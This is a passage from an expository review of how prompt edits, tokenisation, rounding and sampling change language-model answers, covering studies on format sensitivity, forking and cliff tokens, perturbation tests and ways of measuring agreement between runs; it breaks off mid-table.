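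Two deterministic engines can also give different results. Xin and colleagues ran the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K with Qwen3-30B-A3B at several levels of load. The standard engine's answer changed with the load on 33 problems. SGLang's deterministic mode scored 93.63% at every load, and Detent scored 94.16% at two of the loads, a difference of seven problems. A difference that small could easily be chance, but each engine would repeat its own score on every run, so an evaluator who saw only one engine's score might mistake repeatability for precision. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling several answers per problem and reporting the average with error bars, or using FP32 if computing power allows only one greedy run.

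Determinism doesn't guarantee correctness either. Qin and colleagues point out that an engine whose logits were always 0 would be perfectly deterministic.

The guarantee also covers only identical prompts. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, answers changed when Llama's prompt template inserted a new date after midnight. A deterministic engine would have reproduced each day's answers, including any differences between them. If a reworded question gets a different answer from such an engine, the rewording must have caused the change, because the rounding follows the same rules both times. But you can't tell from one pair of answers whether the new wording made that answer more likely in general or only changed the outcome of a near-tie.

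## Small edits to the prompt

Rounding usually changes a word only where two tokens are nearly tied. Editing the prompt, even by a single space, can move the logits much further because it changes the input itself. Some edits change many individual answers but hardly affect overall accuracy, while others change accuracy by tens of percentage points.

### Early experiments

Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, tested ChatGPT (a version of GPT-3.5) and three sizes of Llama 2 at temperature 0. In most tasks, the model had to choose a label, for example to say whether a film review is positive or a comment is toxic. The basic prompt asked for the answer as a Python list. Adding one space at the start or end of this prompt changed more than 500 of ChatGPT's 11,000 answers.

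The table gives the accuracy for some of their prompts, averaged over eleven tasks. The Llama software removes spaces around a prompt, so the first two edits don't apply to it.

| Prompt | ChatGPT | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Python list | 78.6% | 65.0% |
| Python list, space at the start | 78.5% | – |
| Python list, space at the end | 78.4% | – |
| Python list, "Hello." at the start | 78.0% | 63.3% |
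| Python list, "Thank you." at the end | 78.0% | 64.4% |
| No format requested | 79.6% | 65.2% |
| JSON | 78.5% | 68.8% |
| CSV | 73.2% | 63.9% |
| XML | 74.4% | 56.2% |

Adding a space to the end of the prompt lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 0.2 points, a net loss of about 22 correct answers. If exactly 500 answers changed, each from right to wrong or the reverse, then 261 got worse and 239 got better. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would miss almost all of these changes.

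A few of these answers might have changed even without the extra space, because commercial services don't always return the same output for the same prompt at temperature 0, but such changes are rare when the answer is a single label.

Asking for an output format had a larger effect. Each format changed at least 10% of answers compared with requesting none, and XML and CSV also lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points. Turning on OpenAI's setting that forces the output to be valid JSON lowered ChatGPT's accuracy from 78.5% to 73.2%, even though the prompt was the same.

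A few months earlier, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, had studied the layout of prompts that include solved examples. They wrote rules for generating layouts in which each field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and the text itself. Two layouts count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so they can differ only in separators, spacing, capitalization and option numbering.

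For each of 53 classification tasks, they picked ten equivalent formats at random and measured the model's accuracy m with each format p. They defined the spread as

spread = maxᵢ m(pᵢ) − minᵢ m(pᵢ)

The median spread across models and numbers of examples was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The spread persisted in larger models, with more examples, and after training to follow instructions.

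If a format only changed individual answers at random, the best and worst of ten formats on 1,000 questions would still differ by at most about 5 points on average. The median spread is therefore not far above what chance could produce, but the largest spreads are far above it.

Sclar and colleagues also give examples in which one small change had a large effect.

| Change to the format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
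|---|---|---|
| Remove the colons after "passage" and "answer" | 4.3% | 82.6% |
| Add a space after "Passage::" and "Answer::" | 7.6% | 63.8% |
| Write "COMMENT" and "ANSWER" in lower case | 61.4% | 71.4% |

The first task has four possible labels, so random guessing would get about 25% right. An accuracy of 4.3% means the format biased the model towards particular wrong labels.

The effects of small prompt edits are hard to predict. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row to a prompt and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did in about 33% of cases, which is what we would expect if the three accuracies were in random order.

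The spread also grows as researchers test more formats, so testing ten gives only a lower bound on it. To search 320 formats with less computation, Sclar and colleagues used Thompson sampling. The program keeps a range of plausible accuracies for each format. In each round, it draws one value from each range, tests the format with the highest draw on a few more questions and updates that format's range. It spends half its evaluations looking for the best format and half looking for the worst.

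With this search, the median spread was 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B, and the largest spreads were 56 and 88 points, respectively. The researchers scored the two models differently. For LLaMA, they ranked the valid answers by probability, while for GPT-3.5 they checked whether the output began with the right answer.

### Whether newer models are less sensitive

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, two commercial models from 2025, alongside several open models. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost with the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

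| Model | Characters added around the prompt | Typos and other changes to words | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.8 | 9.3 | 5.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6.7 | 7.5 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.4 | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.6 | 9.4 | 0.0 |

The added characters were five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt. They hardly changed the scores of the two commercial models, but Llama 3.1 8B lost more than a fifth of its points. By this measure, the strongest models have become much less sensitive to meaningless characters.

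The losses in the second column are similar for all five models, but those edits aren't small. By default, the program that adds typos gives every word a 50% chance of having one. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 2 points to typos alone on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with its usual settings. Letting Claude reason step by step reduced its average loss only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points, on the edits that the researchers repeated this way. They ran each test only once, so the table includes some random variation.

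Separators between solved examples can still have a very large effect. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols as the separator, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. Accuracy on MMLU varied by 18 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 24 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29 for Gemma-2-9B. The 70-billion-parameter Llama was no more stable than the 8-billion-parameter one.

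GPT-4o scored 78.6% when the examples in its prompt were separated by "@" and 33.0% when they were separated by "?". This 46-point range overstates the usual effect, because GPT-4o averaged 69.3% over all the separators, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, so "?" was about four standard deviations below the average. But a user who happened to choose "?" would have no warning. The test included no models later than GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether they have the same problem. Su and colleagues found that telling the model which character separates the examples made it more stable and raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 14 points.

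Models also still differ in how they handle requested output formats. In *Format Sensitivity Index*, Mehta (2026) gave four open models the same questions with five kinds of formatting instruction. The difference in score between the best and worst instruction averaged 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B and 76 points for Phi-4. When the instruction asked for JSON, Phi-4 began 85% of its answers with a code-block marker, and the grading program could read only 2.8% of its answers. The low score is therefore a poor measure of how many questions Phi-4 could answer. Mehta also cut off every answer after 24 tokens, which leaves almost no room to reason when an instruction asks for reasoning first.

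Rewording a question can turn a model's correct answer into a wrong one, though any single paraphrase rarely does. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports tests with paraphrases from a model built to expose factual mistakes. On questions that GPT-5 had first answered correctly, one paraphrase led to a wrong answer 5% to 10% of the time, depending on the question set. With several paraphrases of each question, at least one led to a wrong answer 12% to 26% of the time.

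These figures probably overstate the effect of wording, because they count only questions that GPT-5 got right the first time. If GPT-5 answers a question correctly 90% of the time, it has a 10% chance of getting it wrong when asked again in the same words, and a higher chance of getting it wrong at least once over several attempts.

The strongest models are less sensitive to stray characters than the models of 2023, but none of these studies found a model that always ignores them. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an earlier comparison of prompts in plain text, Markdown, JSON and YAML, in which the more capable GPT-4 was less sensitive to the format than GPT-3.5, though still somewhat sensitive.

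### How an edit changes the computation

An edit often changes which tokens the model reads. English tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, usually attach a space to the word that follows it. A vocabulary can therefore contain "February" both with and without a space in front, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) points out that the model has a separate representation for each.

After a prompt that ends with "Answer:", a model may write "B" as a token with or without a leading space. Researchers don't always agree on which version to use in tests. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports that even Lighteval, a widely used evaluation program, treats this space differently for different datasets.

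An edit at the end of a prompt can do more damage, because it can cut off part of a token. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Llama 3.2. After "natural language", the model gives the token "processing" a probability of 79%. If the prompt ends with "natural language processin", the model gives "g" a probability of 0.2%. The tokeniser always encoded "processing" as one token in the training text, so the separate tokens "process" and "in" are a sign that the word is not "processing".

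A space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem. The tokens for most English words that could come next already start with a space, so a separate space makes the model more likely to produce something else.

Xu and colleagues asked models to repeat a sentence, with the first part of the answer already written for them. When that part ended in the middle of a token, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%, and larger models did no better. Even careful users can end a prompt in the middle of a token. In Chinese, which doesn't put spaces between words, 14% to 25% of word boundaries fall inside a token, depending on the tokeniser. Some decoding methods add up the probabilities of all the token sequences that fit the prompt, and one of these restored accuracy on the repetition task to 100%.

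Small edits to the prompt also affect how well models write code. *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that had to complete programs from HumanEval with nine prompt endings that should have made no difference. It solved between 0% and 34% of the tasks, depending on the ending. It did worst when the prompt ended with either a space and a line break or two line breaks.

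ChatGPT lost only 0.2 points from a space at the end of the prompt, probably because chat software adds a marker after the user's message. The model starts its answer after that marker, so the space doesn't split the answer's first token.

An edit in the middle of a prompt also changes the hidden states of every later token, because those tokens attend to the changed ones. This includes the last hidden state, from which the model predicts the first word of its answer. Sclar and colleagues measured this effect in LLaMA-2-7B by taking the last hidden state for 1,000 questions in each of ten formats. A classifier given 100 numbers derived from this state identified the prompt's format at least 98% of the time on all 31 tasks.

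These changes are much larger than rounding errors. In Khan and Kumar R's experiment, BF16 rounding rarely shifted a rival logit by more than 0.375. In the "processing" example, the probability of the obvious continuation fell from 79% to 0.2%, a drop of about 6 in natural log, or 16 times the rounding shift. A split word is an extreme case, but it shows that an edit can reverse a margin too large for rounding to reverse.

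Su and colleagues also examined attention while the models looked up entries in a dictionary given in the prompt. With separators that gave good results, the models put more attention on the tokens needed for the answer.

### Noise and information

An edit acts as noise if it changes answers in no particular direction. Adding a space to ChatGPT's prompt comes close to this, because about as many answers improved as got worse. The answers that changed weren't mainly the ones that people find difficult. Salinas and Morstatter took comments that at least 100 people had rated as toxic or not, and compared how much the raters disagreed with how often a model changed its label across prompts. The correlations were weak, and the strongest were negative, so a comment on which the model is nearly tied between labels isn't necessarily one that people find unclear.

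Other edits give the model information about what kind of text comes next. Language models learn from documents in which layout, style and content go together, so a change of style can change the content the model predicts. *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for rewriting prompts, gives this as a reason to expect that switching from formal to casual wording will change an answer.

Information in a prompt can change a model's answers even when it is irrelevant to the question. *What's the Difference?* (2025) describes an experiment in which a model had to agree or disagree with 500 statements of opinion. When line breaks separated the parts of the prompt, the model agreed with about half of the statements, and extra spaces gave a similar result. When a double bar separated the parts, it disagreed with 92% of the statements and copied the double bar into 23% of its answers. The double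 bar has no obvious connection with disagreement, but its effect was far too consistent to be noise.

The totals for line breaks and spaces are similar, but the model may have answered many statements differently. For example, it could agree with half the statements each time, but with a different half.

A single space can also change a model's answers. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports an experiment on a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The researchers started each of its answers with "Okay,". Adding a space before this word raised the model's refusals of unsafe requests from 38.3% to 81.9% and cut its harmful responses from 42.4% to 0.2%. With the space and no comma, it refused unsafe requests just as often but only 4% of safe ones, so the space didn't simply make it refuse everything. The title suggests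 that the space has this effect because the version with it resembles different training text.

If edits to a prompt only add noise, combining the answers from many versions should cancel much of it. When Salinas and Morstatter took ChatGPT's most common answer across several output formats, its accuracy was 79.9%, slightly higher than with the best single format. But if most versions share a misleading cue, combining them will preserve the mistakes it causes.

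### A date in the template

Software sometimes edits the prompt without the user noticing. Chat models read a user's message inside a template, which adds markers and often some standard text. Llama 3.2's template adds the date. When Cooper and colleagues compared GPUs, the date raised the measured divergence by up to 37.6 percentage points, which looked like a hardware fault.

Further tests would have seemed to confirm the wrong explanation. Runs with different seeds also diverged, which looks like a server that can't reproduce its own output. More precise arithmetic, meant to remove hardware differences, didn't help because the two prompts were different. Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill, whose templates contain no date, were unaffected.

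An evaluator can catch a changed date in the prompt by comparing the exact tokens that each run receives before comparing the outputs. Using the same date in every run, as Cooper and colleagues did, prevents the problem, but a fixed date isn't always suitable outside a test. The date doesn't matter for a mathematics problem, but a model needs it to work out how old someone is today.

### Comparing distributions instead of single answers

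The first section mentioned a test that separates the effect of an edit from the chance variation of sampling. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, set it out in four steps:

1. Sample k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the edited one.
2. Use a separate model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity s of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their lists, so answers with similar meanings score close to 1. Collect the similarities between pairs of original answers (P₀) and the similarities between original and edited answers (P₁).
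3. Measure how far apart these two sets are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each set with the average of the two.
4. Mix all 2k answers together, divide them at random into two new groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of random divisions that give a divergence at least as large as the real one.

With M = ½(P₀ + P₁), the divergence in step 3 is

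ω = ½ KL(P₀ ‖ M) + ½ KL(P₁ ‖ M)

where KL is the KL divergence.

In an invented example, a user asks a model whether a patient should take a certain drug, then asks again with "Hello." in front. The model answers yes four times to the first prompt, and yes once and no three times to the second. For simplicity, two answers have a similarity of 1 if they give the same advice and 0 if they don't.

All six pairs of original answers agree, so P₀ is 100% agreement. Of the 16 pairs that combine an original answer with an edited one, 4 agree, so P₁ is 25% agreement. Their average M is 62.5% agreement. Using natural logs,

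KL(P₀ ‖ M) = ln(1 / 0.625) = 0.470

KL(P₁ ‖ M) = 0.25 · ln(0.25 / 0.625) + 0.75 · ln(0.75 / 0.375) = 0.291

so ω is the average of these, 0.38.

The mixed pile has five yes answers and three no answers. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight as the first group, few enough to list them all instead of sampling.

| Yes answers in the first group | Number of ways | Agreement within the group | Agreement between groups | ω |
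|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 0.38 |
| 3 | 30 | 50% | 50% | 0.00 |
| 2 | 30 | 33% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 5 | 50% | 25% | 0.03 |

Only the 5 divisions in the first row reach 0.38, so p = 5 / 70, or about 7%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, even though the advice seems to have reversed. With five answers to each prompt, all yes for the first and one yes for the second, p would be 6 / 252, or 2.4%.

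Rauba and colleagues tried the test on GPT-3.5 by putting "Act as" and a profession in front of a medical question. Medical professions did not significantly change the answers, but a range of unrelated professions did. The test can therefore distinguish a change that matters from one that doesn't, at least when the difference is this clear.

They also paraphrased questions and counted how often the answers changed by a statistically significant amount. The rate was 5% for GPT-3.5, 15% for GPT-4, 25% for Llama-3.1-8B and 33% for Gemma-2-9B, and they conclude that stronger models are more robust. The evidence is thin. A 5% significance threshold gives about 5% false alarms when an edit has no effect, so GPT-3.5's rate is what chance would produce. GPT-4's rate had a standard deviation of 30 points across repetitions. GPT-2 is a much weaker model than Llama-3.1-8B but had a lower rate, 18%.

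The values of ω are also easy to misread. GPT-3.5 had an average ω of 0.22, although its answers hardly ever changed significantly. With few samples, two sets of similarities will differ somewhat even if the edit had no effect, so ω means little without the values from random divisions for comparison.

The result also depends on how the test measures similarity, as Rauba and colleagues acknowledge. "He should take the drug" and "He should not take the drug" share most of their words, and if the model that measures similarity gives them a high score, the test could miss that they give opposite advice.

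The test only works if answers to the same prompt vary, and they don't under greedy decoding on a deterministic engine. If the edit reverses a single near-tie between tokens, all four answers to the edited prompt will differ from all four answers to the original. The test will then show a significant change (p = 2 / 70) even if the probabilities behind the two texts are almost identical.

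## Tokens that decide where a text ends up

An edited prompt, a rounding error or a random draw can change a word in the middle of an answer, but most such changes don't affect the conclusion. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, tested this with Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, on 100 mathematics problems that it solves only some of the time. At up to 64 positions where the model was unusually uncertain about the next token, a program picked at random among all tokens with a probability of at least 1%. With these random choices, 51.8% of the model's continuations reached the right answer, compared with 50.2% when it wrote normally. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2.0 to 5.3 points, so the random choices had no clear effect on accuracy.

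A few tokens, the forking tokens, do decide the answer.

### How one choice changes the odds

Suppose a model is about to write either token A, with a probability of 0.6, or token B, with a probability of 0.4. After A it reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and after B only 20% of the time. Before the choice, its chance of a right answer is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

Writing A raises the chance by 28 points, and writing B lowers it by 42. The chance before a choice is always the average of the chances after it, weighted by the probability of each option, so the weighted changes cancel (0.6 × 28 = 0.4 × 42).

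A token that a model writes with probability p can lower the chance of a right answer by at most 1 − p. A token with a probability of 99%, for example, can lower it by at most one percentage point.

### Finding forking tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, search for forking tokens by resampling, which means generating many continuations from the same starting point.

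1. The model writes one answer with greedy decoding, which serves as the base text.
2. At each position, the researchers list up to ten tokens that the model could have written there with a probability of at least 5%.
3. For each listed token w, they keep the base text up to that position, add w and let the model write 30 continuations.
4. A second model extracts the final answer from each continuation.

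They then calculate the outcome distribution at position t:

oₜ = Σ_w p(w) · oₜ,w

Here p(w) is the probability of token w at that position, and oₜ,w gives the share of each final answer among the continuations that begin with w. In the example with A and B, the right answer's share is 0.9 in oₜ,A, 0.2 in oₜ,B and 0.62 in oₜ. According to the paper, each sampled continuation is also weighted by its own probability. Sampling already returns likely continuations more often, so these weights count their probability twice, and a plain average would be enough.

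To find abrupt changes, Bigelow and colleagues measure how far oₜ is from the distribution at the start of the text. A change-point model fits these distances with straight lines and estimates where one line ends and the next begins. They count a text as having a change point if one or more breaks are at least nine times as probable as none.

They tested GPT-3.5 on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

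| Task | Texts with at least one change point |
|---|---|
| Say whether a coin is still heads up after some flips | 0% |
| Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (AQuA) | 30% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% |

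With so few questions per task, a share near 30% could easily be wrong by 15 points. Some change points are also unsurprising. In the task with the highest share, the distribution often stayed uncertain until the model wrote the answer.

Other change points came much earlier. One HotpotQA question depended on identifying an American actress born on June 19, 1972. At the start, the most common answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. At token 34, the base text named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day in 1967, and from then on nearly all continuations ended with her name. The model's estimated confidence would have been about 40% at the first token and nearly 100% at the last.

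In a physics question, the model worked out an equation that gives 8.9, the correct answer, but then wrote 9.8. The token "9" had a probability of 54% at that position, and "8" had 29%.

Punctuation can also affect which answer a model reaches. In a mathematics problem about electricity use, the most common final answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening parenthesis after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by". The correct answer, 21, had been the most common at the start. The parenthesis only introduced a remark that the solution didn't need. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that two outcomes may both be likely, each with slightly different phrasing, so an unimportant word can determine which one follows.

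*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes similar cases in Llama-3.2-3B. In one, the model wrote a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of its calculation. When the researchers weakened its preference for frequent tokens, the model chose a word it had already ranked second or third and solved the problem. They present these cases only as illustrations.

Bigelow and colleagues also estimated how often a sampled text would leave the base text at a fork. Let hₜ be the total probability, at position t, of alternative tokens whose outcomes differ greatly from the base token's. For two possible answers, the threshold they used corresponds to a shift of about 42 percentage points in their probabilities. The chance of avoiding all such tokens is the product of 1 − hₜ over all positions. If hₜ were 1% at each of 100 positions, 37% of texts would avoid them all.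 The average chance of avoiding every fork was between 13% and 33%, depending on the task.

These figures call for caution because the average for the coin task was 20%. Bigelow and colleagues report that most outcome distributions in that task barely changed and that GPT-3.5 was certain of its answer from the start. If nearly all continuations end in the same answer, few alternative tokens can lead to a different one.

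Sampling noise can also look like a fork. When an answer's true share is 50%, an estimate from 30 continuations has a standard deviation of 9 points, so the curve moves up and down even where the true share stays the same. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on 100 MMLU questions with 200 continuations per token for Llama-3-8B and per sentence for a DeepSeek reasoning model, and used 1,000 for two questions. The curves became smooth almost everywhere, but a few sharp jumps remained. The differences between repeated estimates shrank with the square root of the number of continuations, as expected from sampling noise. Real forks therefore exist but are rarer than small samples suggest. The analysis of jumps of at least 20 points covers 21 questions.

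### Tokens and sentences in mathematical reasoning

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, looked for single tokens that make a right answer much less likely. They took one sampled answer to each of 230 mathematics problems from each of seven models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and generated 64 continuations from every position. They call a token a cliff if the estimated chance of a right answer drops by more than

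0.1 + 1.645 · SE

where SE is the standard error of the drop. In practice, the drop has to be at least 18 to 24 points. Of the 1,610 answers, 358 had at least one cliff.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B had to add up the distinct prime factors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 where the 3 belonged and answered 22 instead of 25. Most continuations from that 7 gave a wrong answer.

To test whether cliffs cause failures, Ko and colleagues cut off wrong answers just before or just after the first cliff and had the model continue from there. On GSM1K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer 60% of the time when it continued from just before the cliff and 23% when it continued from just after. *Finding the Cracks* (2026) similarly reports that replacing the tokens it identified as critical raised reasoning accuracy much more than replacing random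 tokens.

Of the answers with a cliff, 32% were still correct. In one answer by Qwen3-4B, the chance of success fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at a later one. It then rose to 80% after the model wrote "But wait" and began to correct its arithmetic.

However, many of the cliffs are probably false alarms. Ko and colleagues call a cliff "deterministic" if the model gave the token a probability above 99%, which was the case for 48% of Qwen3-8B's cliffs and 22% of Llama-3.1-8B's. A token with a probability that high can't lower the true chance of success by more than one point, so an estimated drop of 18 points must come from noise in the estimates. If the true chance stayed at 50% for 300 tokens, the rule would flag about one of them as a cliff by luck.

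The new continuations also support this. For Gemma-3-4B on MATH500, the chance of success fell from 48% just before the first cliff to 39% just after it. That 9-point drop is half the smallest drop that counts as a cliff. Ko and colleagues conclude that as models grow, their errors come less from unlucky sampling and more from deterministic mistakes. A simpler explanation is that larger models have fewer real cliffs, so false alarms make up a larger share of those detected.

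Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per answer, and a single token is hard to interpret. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the importance of whole sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and ten problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect answer. The answers averaged 144 sentences.

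To measure a sentence S, they generated 100 continuations from just after it and 100 from just before it. In the second set, the model wrote a new sentence in place of S, and they kept only the continuations in which the new sentence had a clearly different meaning. The importance of S is the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets:

importance(S) = KL( answers with a different sentence ‖ answers with S )

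Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or went back over earlier work mattered more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations. In a cruder test, where researchers interrupt the model after each sentence and force it to answer, calculations seem to matter most. But that test can miss the sentence that led the model to do the calculation, because the model has to answer before it finishes calculating.

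In one problem, a model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five base-16 digits with four binary digits each make 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The chance of a right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model switched to converting the number to decimal first, and the chance rose sharply. It eventually gave the correct answer, 19.

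A sentence that contains a necessary idea can still score low if the model would usually reach that idea later without it. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully deal with such cases. The results also come from problems on which the model was unsure, so they don't show how often sentences change the answer to an easy problem.

### Near-ties and forking tokens

A near-tie in the scores at one position makes the token there easy to flip. Whether that position is also a fork, where a flip matters, depends on what the model writes afterwards.

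The table below uses invented positions to show what happens if rounding raises B's logit by one BF16 step of 0.125 relative to A's. The last two columns give the chance of a correct answer before and after this change. In the greedy column, the model takes the most likely token at this position and samples the rest of the text.

| Position | Probability of A and B | Right answers after A and B | Greedy choice | Sampled choice |
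|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie without a fork | 51%, 49% | 62%, 62% | 62% → 62% | 62% → 62% |
| Fork without a near-tie | 60%, 40% | 90%, 20% | 90% → 90% | 62% → 60% |
| Near-tie and fork | 51%, 49% | 90%, 20% | 90% → 20% | 56% → 54% |

Rounding errors do the most harm when a model decodes greedily and its two most likely next tokens are almost equally probable but lead to different outcomes. When the model samples instead, the same error changes the chance of a right answer by only about two percentage points.

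At many forks, rounding errors are usually too small to change which token the model picks, but sampling can change it. In the physics question, the logit of "9" exceeded that of "8" by ln(54 / 29) ≈ 0.62. BF16 rounding rarely moved a score that far in the model that Khan and Kumar R measured, whereas a random draw would pick "8" 29% of the time.

Most near-ties also seem harmless. Yang and colleagues chose 500 positions, nearly all among the 5% where Qwen3-1.7B was most uncertain about the next token. About five tokens per position had a probability of at least 1%, and the researchers generated 128 continuations from each. On average, the best token at a position led to the right answer 7.3 percentage points more often than the worst.

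Even this small gap may be mostly noise. If five tokens all had the same 50% chance of success, the best and worst estimates from 128 continuations each would differ by about 10 points on average. With a 10% chance, the difference would be about 6 points. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations ranked pairs of tokens correctly 58.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the choice of token probably mattered a little at some positions.

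A token's probability is a poor predictor of whether it leads to the right answer. Ranking the tokens by probability scored 50.9% in the same test, although noise in the estimated success rates would pull any method towards 50%. Bigelow and colleagues likewise found almost no correlation in GPT-3.5 between a token's probability and the probability that it was a change point.

These studies don't measure how often near-ties and forks coincide. If the two were unrelated, a text with many near-ties and few forks would usually change its wording long before it changed its answer. That would fit the results of Du and colleagues, who found that most of a model's programs differed between BF16 and FP16, but nearly all either passed in both formats or failed in both.

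### The cost and the choice of base text

The method is expensive because each continuation runs to the end of the text. With N continuations from each of T positions, the model has to write about

N · T² / 2

tokens. An answer of 1,000 tokens needs 32 million tokens at 64 continuations per position, and an answer of 4,000 tokens needs 512 million. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours for their 1,610 answers. Bigelow and colleagues spent about a million tokens, or $2, on each of their much shorter GPT-3.5 texts.

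Checking only some positions saves money but can miss a fork. In *Forking Fast*, the error near forks more than doubled when the distance between checked positions rose from 4 to 16 tokens, and at 32 the method effectively missed the fork. Smoothing works better, using a program that looks for breaks in the outcome distribution and pools the continuations from neighbouring positions between breaks. With 30 continuations at every fourth token, this was about as accurate as 100 continuations without smoothing, although it didn't help around the largest forks.

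The method also needs the probability of each alternative token, which some companies don't reveal. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) notes that Anthropic's interface doesn't provide these probabilities, so outsiders can only estimate them indirectly.

The results also depend on the base text. In the example with A and B, a greedy base text always contains A, so the chance of a right answer rises from 62% to 90% at that position. A sampled base text contains B 40% of the time, and B lowers the chance to 20%. Greedy texts leave out every unlikely token, and those can lower the chance of a right answer the most. In Llama-3.1-8B, 53% of the cliffs that Ko and colleagues found in sampled answers were tokens that greedy decoding would not have chosen.

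Bigelow and colleagues partly avoid this problem by recording the outcomes after each alternative token, including those that the base text doesn't use. If B leads to a wrong answer, they would see this error even with a greedy base text. But they examine only positions in the base text, so they would miss another fork a few words after B.

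## Different wording, same meaning

Most flipped tokens don't change a text's conclusion, so two runs can split at an early word and still give the same answer. The answers about Richard Feynman, for example, split into "Queens, New York" and "New York City", but both name the same city. How often runs agree depends on the question and on what researchers compare, since two texts can share a final answer but give different reasons for it.

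### Four ways to measure agreement

In this invented example, a model answers "Is 91 a prime number?" four times.

| Run | Answer |
|---|---|
| A | No, because 91 is 7 × 13. |
| B | No. You can divide it by 7. |
| C | No, because you can divide it by 3. |
| D | Yes, because only 1 and 91 divide it. |

Exact match, the strictest measure, counts two texts as the same only if every character is identical, and no two of these texts match. It requires no judgement, but it treats a moved comma the same as a reversed conclusion.

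Parsed-answer agreement compares only the final answers, which a program extracts from each text. Runs A, B and C agree by this measure, although the reason given in C is false. The result also depends on the extraction program. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) warn in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* that their program contains many hand-written rules, so repeating their experiment might not give exactly the same figures.

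Embedding similarity also works for open questions, which have no final answer to extract. Like the test that Rauba and colleagues used on edited prompts, it compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of texts. Texts on the same subject get high scores even when they disagree, so A and D could look alike. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured this problem on answers from 43 models to open-ended prompts. Pairs of answers to different prompts had a median similarity of about 0.11. Pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified the ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, a threshold that earlier work had treated as a sign of convergence.

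Researchers can also sort answers into groups that mean the same thing. They either let an algorithm group the embeddings that lie close together or ask a language model to read each answer and label its main idea. Counting the groups can overstate the variety if one group holds nearly all the answers, so Schaeffer and colleagues calculate an effective number of groups:

effective number = exp( −Σ p · ln p )

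Here p is the share of answers in each group. Two equally common groups give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4. In the example, A and B form one group, and C and D each form their own, which gives 2.8.

The weakness of this approach is that the groups depend on the rules used to form them. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on twelve topics and ran three clustering algorithms on the answers. One algorithm found 22 to 41 clusters per topic, another 6 to 17 and the third 4 to 23. Labels from a language model also depended on the rules. For metaphors about time, the effective number was 6.2 when the researchers counted every metaphor in every answer and 1.9 when they left out answers that offered several.

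### Raw text and final answers at temperature 0

Atil and colleagues asked five models each multiple-choice question ten times through hosted services, at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. They measured the share of questions on which all ten runs agreed, both by exact match and by parsed answer. The table shows the results for GPT-4o with a few solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs |
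|---|---|---|
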